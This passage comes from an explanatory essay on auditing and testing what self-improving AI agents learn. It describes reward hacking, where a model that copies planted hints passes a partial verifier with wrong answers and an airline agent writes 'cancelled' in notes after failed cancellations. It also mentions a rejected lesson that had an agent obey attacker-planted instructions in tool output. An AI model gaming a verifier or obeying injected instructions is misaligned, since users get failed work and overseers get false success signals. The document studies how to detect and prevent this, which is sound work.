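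### What the proof assumes

The proof holds the verifier and the definition of a correct response fixed throughout training. It also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. The second assumption only simplifies the argument, because a verifier that also rejected some correct responses would leave more possible worlds to tell apart.

The proof's most important assumption is that nobody has any other information about which accepted responses are correct, but developers usually have some. The record includes the full text of each response, and anyone who knows how the airline's systems work could rule out world C immediately. A monitor that flags suspicious notes relies on such knowledge and may work well. The proof therefore shows only that a monitor's success must depend on something other than the verifier's rewards, not that monitors usually fail. A developer should be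 able to say what a monitor's success depends on before trusting it.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one, and proved that if any kind of corruption is possible, no learning method can guarantee good results. As one remedy, they considered letting the agent also learn about a situation's value from other places, so that a fault in one place would not corrupt all the evidence.

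An audit can provide that separate evidence only if the auditor uses a different source from the verifier. An auditor who also reads the notes field will make the same mistake. The airline's auditors would do better to check whether the seat is back on sale.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use the results of audits to change what the model learns. At each step, they estimate two directions in which training could move the model's weights. Direction *g* increases the share of accepted responses fastest, and direction *h* increases the share of accepted errors fastest. Moving against *h* would reduce errors, but it could also reduce correct responses, because both may depend on the same weights. The correction therefore uses only the part of *h* that has no immediate effect on acceptance:

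*v* = *h* − (*g*·*h* / *g*·*g*) × *g*.

Training then moves in the direction *g* − λ*v*, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g* = (4, 0) and *h* = (3, 2), so *v* = (0, 2). The table shows how fast each share starts to change, in arbitrary units.

| Direction of training | Accepted responses | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
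| *g*, without a correction | +16 | +12 | +4 |
| *g* − 2*v* | +16 | +4 | +12 |
| *g* − 4*v* | +16 | −4 | +20 |

Acceptance grows at the same rate in all three rows, so whatever the correction takes away from accepted errors, it adds to correct responses. If the correction is too weak, as in the second row, errors still increase.

Auditing a random sample of the accepted responses is enough to estimate *h*. If auditors check a quarter of the responses, each error they find counts as four. Search engines use the same kind of weighting for clicks on results that few people see.

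The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each task gave the model six digits and a lookup table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so a correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a mistake among the first ten, so if the model copied the hint, the verifier accepted a wrong answer. The model had already been trained on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each reinforcement learning run then used 320 responses. The results table gives averages over five runs, measured on new problems.

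| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's rewards only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With the verifier alone, the reward rose to nearly 100% while the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Full audits unsurprisingly succeeded, because auditing every accepted response amounts to having a perfect verifier. The last row is more useful because all five runs improved with an average of 72 audits each instead of 293. This fits the earlier finding that small shares of true answers can keep self-rated training stable.

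Subtracting *h* itself worked about as well in the end, with 98.4% of answers correct under full audits. Using *v* mainly made progress faster. After five of the 20 rounds, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of problems were correct with *v*, compared with 65.6% with *h*.

The conditions favoured the correction because the model already gave correct answers about 30% of the time, the audits were always right, and every accepted response had a chance of being checked. In a simpler simulation, errors remained common when auditors always checked the same small part of the responses. An airline that never audited group bookings could likewise keep rewarding failures in them.

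### How many audits are enough

An audit can also simply estimate how often the verifier is wrong. Suppose auditors check *n* accepted attempts, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate among accepted attempts is *r*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the error rate *r* is 5%, the chance that *n* = 59 random audits find no error is 4.8%, and it is smaller for higher rates. So if 59 random audits find no error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take 299 audits without an error.

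A test that allows no errors also fails many good agents. A larger audit can allow a few errors and still give the same protection against an error rate of 5%.

| Audits | Errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The developer must choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 59 audits and extends them to 93 after finding an error gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

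The result applies only to the policy that the auditors checked. If an agent that completes 40 of 100 requests later learns to write "cancelled" in the notes after every failure, 60% of its accepted attempts will be errors, but the old audit will not show this. Each new version therefore needs its own audit. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, would need to check about 280 attempts a day even under the smallest audit plan.

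A random sample can also miss a small group. If 2% of accepted attempts involve customers whom the agent treats differently, 59 random audits have a 30% chance of including none of those attempts. Where a failure would be serious, the airline should draw a separate sample from that group.

### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

Written lessons need a different kind of test, because a lesson can come from a real success and still give bad advice elsewhere. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. It treats each lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases where the lesson fails before adding it to the agent's memory.

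A lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect, and which automatic check can confirm that result. The system then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three kinds of test case:

- Eight target cases, where the lesson should help.
- Sixteen cases chosen to make it fail, such as tasks that resemble the original but call for a different action.
- Sixteen archived cases that the agent already handles correctly.

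By default, the system keeps a lesson that raises the average score on the target cases by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the cases chosen to break it, and lowers the average on archived cases by no more than 1 point. If a useful lesson fails only in cases that a clearer condition could exclude, the system narrows it once and tests it again. It drops lessons that still fail.

For example, an agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". This raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed in 3 of the 16 difficult cases, including some where the user wanted a second event. The system then limited the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event, which reduced the gain to 7.6 points but eliminated the failures. Another lesson told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without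 checking them against the user's request. It helped in several target cases but failed in 5 of the 16 difficult ones, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. No simple condition separated the good cases from the bad, so the system dropped the lesson.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 raised the target score enough to pass but failed the other tests. A developer who checked only whether lessons helped in their intended cases would have kept those too.

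The fairest comparison is with other methods that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The strongest of them was ACE, which continually revises a written playbook. The new method completed 39.8% of WebArena's website tasks, against 26.4% for ACE, and 48.7% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, against 45.6% for ACE. Of the lessons the new method kept, 3.6% made the agent worse on separate test cases, against 7.9% for ACE.

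With the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, the method still completed 38.6% of the WebArena tasks, while the other memory methods using this model completed at most 14.9%. It would be surprising if a testing procedure made the choice of model matter so little, so these scores need independent replication.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, which is a better guide to what each part does.

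| Version | WebArena tasks completed | Harmful lessons among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Lessons without a stated condition, effect or check | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| No cases chosen to break the lesson | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| A language model's verdict instead of automatic checks | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| No archived cases | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Targeted tests also found bad lessons sooner. With eight test cases per lesson, they exposed about twice as many as random cases did.

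The default tests use only 16 cases, so a 5% failure limit allows no failures, since one would be 6.25%. A perfect result in 16 cases rules out only failure rates above 17% at 95% confidence. Ruling out 5% would take 59 cases without a failure. The default settings could not produce the reported average failure rate of 1.28% among kept lessons, so that run may have used more cases.

The eight target cases are even more vulnerable to luck. Suppose an agent completes 60% of them on average, with or without a useless lesson. If the system tries each case once with the lesson and once without, the lesson will appear to help overall about 40% of the time. Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating runs and, where possible, using the same random choices for both versions. They also prove a guarantee for a stricter test that uses confidence bounds and fresh cases after any narrowing, but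 their main test uses raw averages.

The testing takes a lot of computation. Each lesson was tested on 40 cases, and only 104 of 380 lessons were kept, so there were about 146 test cases for every lesson kept, not counting repeats. Together, the reported experiments took about 555,000 language model calls and 841,000 automatic checks.

### Comparing attempts and erasing beliefs

*Hippo* tries to improve lessons earlier, when the agent writes them. The system attempts each task several times with the same memory, and a judge looks for failures and for successes that came from faulty reasoning. If every attempt succeeds for sound reasons, the memory stays unchanged. Otherwise, a language model compares the attempts, proposes a lesson, and merges it with related ones. A lucky success has less influence because the other attempts are likely to show that the approach is unreliable.

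On 764 WebArena tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 64.2% without memory, 64.4% with ReasoningBank and 72.9% with *Hippo*. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.8% without memory to 42.5% with *Hippo*. These gains reflect the whole system, including how it selects lessons for each task, so they don't show how much comparing attempts contributed. The repair of the "answer N/A" lesson combined two changes, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

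The paper suggests comparing memory systems with an agent that simply gets more attempts. It also cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that replacing stored experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower task success. A trial should therefore include a placebo, such as an irrelevant note of the same length, as Nakayashiki's experiment did. Otherwise a developer may credit a lesson with an effect that any extra text would have had.

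Deleting a lesson that an agent has stored can show what effect the lesson had. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put an AI coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island. Thirteen copies spent 30 hours there with no assigned task, recording what they learned in text files. One recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried from a greater height, and the rock stayed where the agent put it.

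The researchers then gave the agents set tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and edited their memories. Deleting the notes on a technique hurt performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. This is good evidence that the notes affected performance, because the model and the task stayed the same and only the notes changed.

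Deletion tests matter because agents may not correct themselves. Cloos and colleagues report that their agents rarely removed anything they had written. The researchers knew how the island worked, but a developer may not know which of an agent's beliefs are false. Testing the deletion of each of 100 notes on 40 cases would take 4,000 runs, and if two notes gave the same bad advice, deleting either one alone might change nothing. A lesson stored in a model's weights has no separate entry to delete, which is a reason to try the lesson as a note first.

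### A procedure for the airline

Suppose the airline's agent proposes this lesson: "After calling the cancellation tool, look up the booking. If it is still active, call the tool again." The lesson came from one conversation, after which the customer thanked the agent. The developer could handle it as follows:

1. Record the source. The developer stores the lesson with the conversation it came from, and notes that the feedback was a thank-you at the end.
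2. Ask what the source could observe. The customer had seen only the agent's message, so the thanks say nothing about the booking.
3. Seek an independent check. Staff find that the seat is back on sale and that the agent's tool call released it.
4. Compare with a baseline. The agent handles copies of past requests with the lesson, without it, and with an irrelevant note instead.
5. Repeat. The developer runs each version several times and changes the order of the requests.
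6. Limit the scope. Some customers want to cancel only one of three flights. Their booking rightly stays active, so the lesson would make the agent call the tool again and perhaps cancel the wrong flight. The developer narrows it to checking the flight that the customer named.
7. Hold the lesson on trial. The agent uses it for a random half of new cancellation requests. If the agent completes 60% without the lesson and the developer hopes for 70%, about 350 requests in each half give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
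8. Audit a sample. Auditors check at least 59 accepted cancellations made with the lesson, with separate samples for storms and group bookings.
9. Keep a way back. The developer can switch off the lesson without changing anything else, and does so if it starts to fail. If the lesson later goes into the model's weights, the developer keeps the previous version.

The booking records alone would support the worse lesson of sending only a confirmation during a storm warning. That lesson would fail at step 4, where copies of the requests run without the airline's own cancellations and the bookings stay active.

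The steps have different amounts of support.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record the source | Judgement |
| Ask what the source could observe | Indirect evidence, from ratings that people gave before and after learning the result |
| Seek an independent check | Experiments, including the automatic checks of Tang and colleagues |
| Compare with a baseline | Experiments with and without lessons, and with irrelevant notes |
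| Repeat | Experiments show that runs vary, but the number of repeats is a judgement |
| Limit the scope | Experiments by Tang and colleagues |
| Hold the lesson on trial with real customers | Judgement, based on how random assignment works elsewhere |
| Audit a sample | Sampling theory, and the small language model of Moya and colleagues |
| Keep a way back | Experiments on monitoring and deleting lessons |

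The monitoring experiment in the last row covers lessons that had already passed their tests. Tang and colleagues track how often each lesson fails to produce its expected effect and stop using it if it fails too often. Lessons failed in 3.1% of later uses with this monitoring and 10.6% without it.

The choice and order of the nine steps are also a judgement, since none of these studies tested them together. Steps that need few resources come first, so that the developer can drop many lessons before running a trial.

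### When strict tests leave too little to learn from

A system that rejects nearly every lesson will avoid bad ones but improve very little. Tang and colleagues compared many settings and found that a deliberately cautious version kept few harmful lessons but gained much less. Very extensive checking used far more resources and gave little or no extra gain. Having too few lessons may also explain why the performance of Kongsilp's models declined when they learned from only about two lessons a day, even though those lessons were mostly sound.

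How strict the tests should be depends on how much harm a bad lesson can do. Suppose an agent proposes 30 good lessons, each worth 1 point, and 70 bad ones. A loose test keeps 90% of the good lessons and 40% of the bad ones, while a strict test keeps 50% and 5%.

| Cost of each bad lesson | Net gain with the loose test | Net gain with the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1 | +11.5 |
| 0.1 points | +24.2 | +14.7 |

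The airline could therefore use a loose test for lessons about the tone of its messages and a strict one for lessons about cancelling bookings. It can also use a looser test for a note it can delete tomorrow than for a change to the model's weights.

Narrowing a lesson is often better than dropping it. When Tang and colleagues dropped every lesson that failed its first test, the agent completed fewer WebArena tasks and the share of harmful lessons was slightly higher. Rejected attempts can also be useful. If a customer thanked the agent for cancelling a booking but an audit shows the booking is still active, the developer shouldn't train the agent to imitate that conversation, but can turn it into a test that future lessons must pass.

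Strict tests can also distort what an agent learns, because some tasks are easier to check than others. If the airline can confirm a cancellation in seconds but needs ten days to confirm a refund, most approved lessons will be about cancellations. A similar imbalance may have hurt Kongsilp's customer-service agents on tasks outside the airline. The developer should count the approved lessons for each kind of task and spend more of the audit budget on the kinds that have few.
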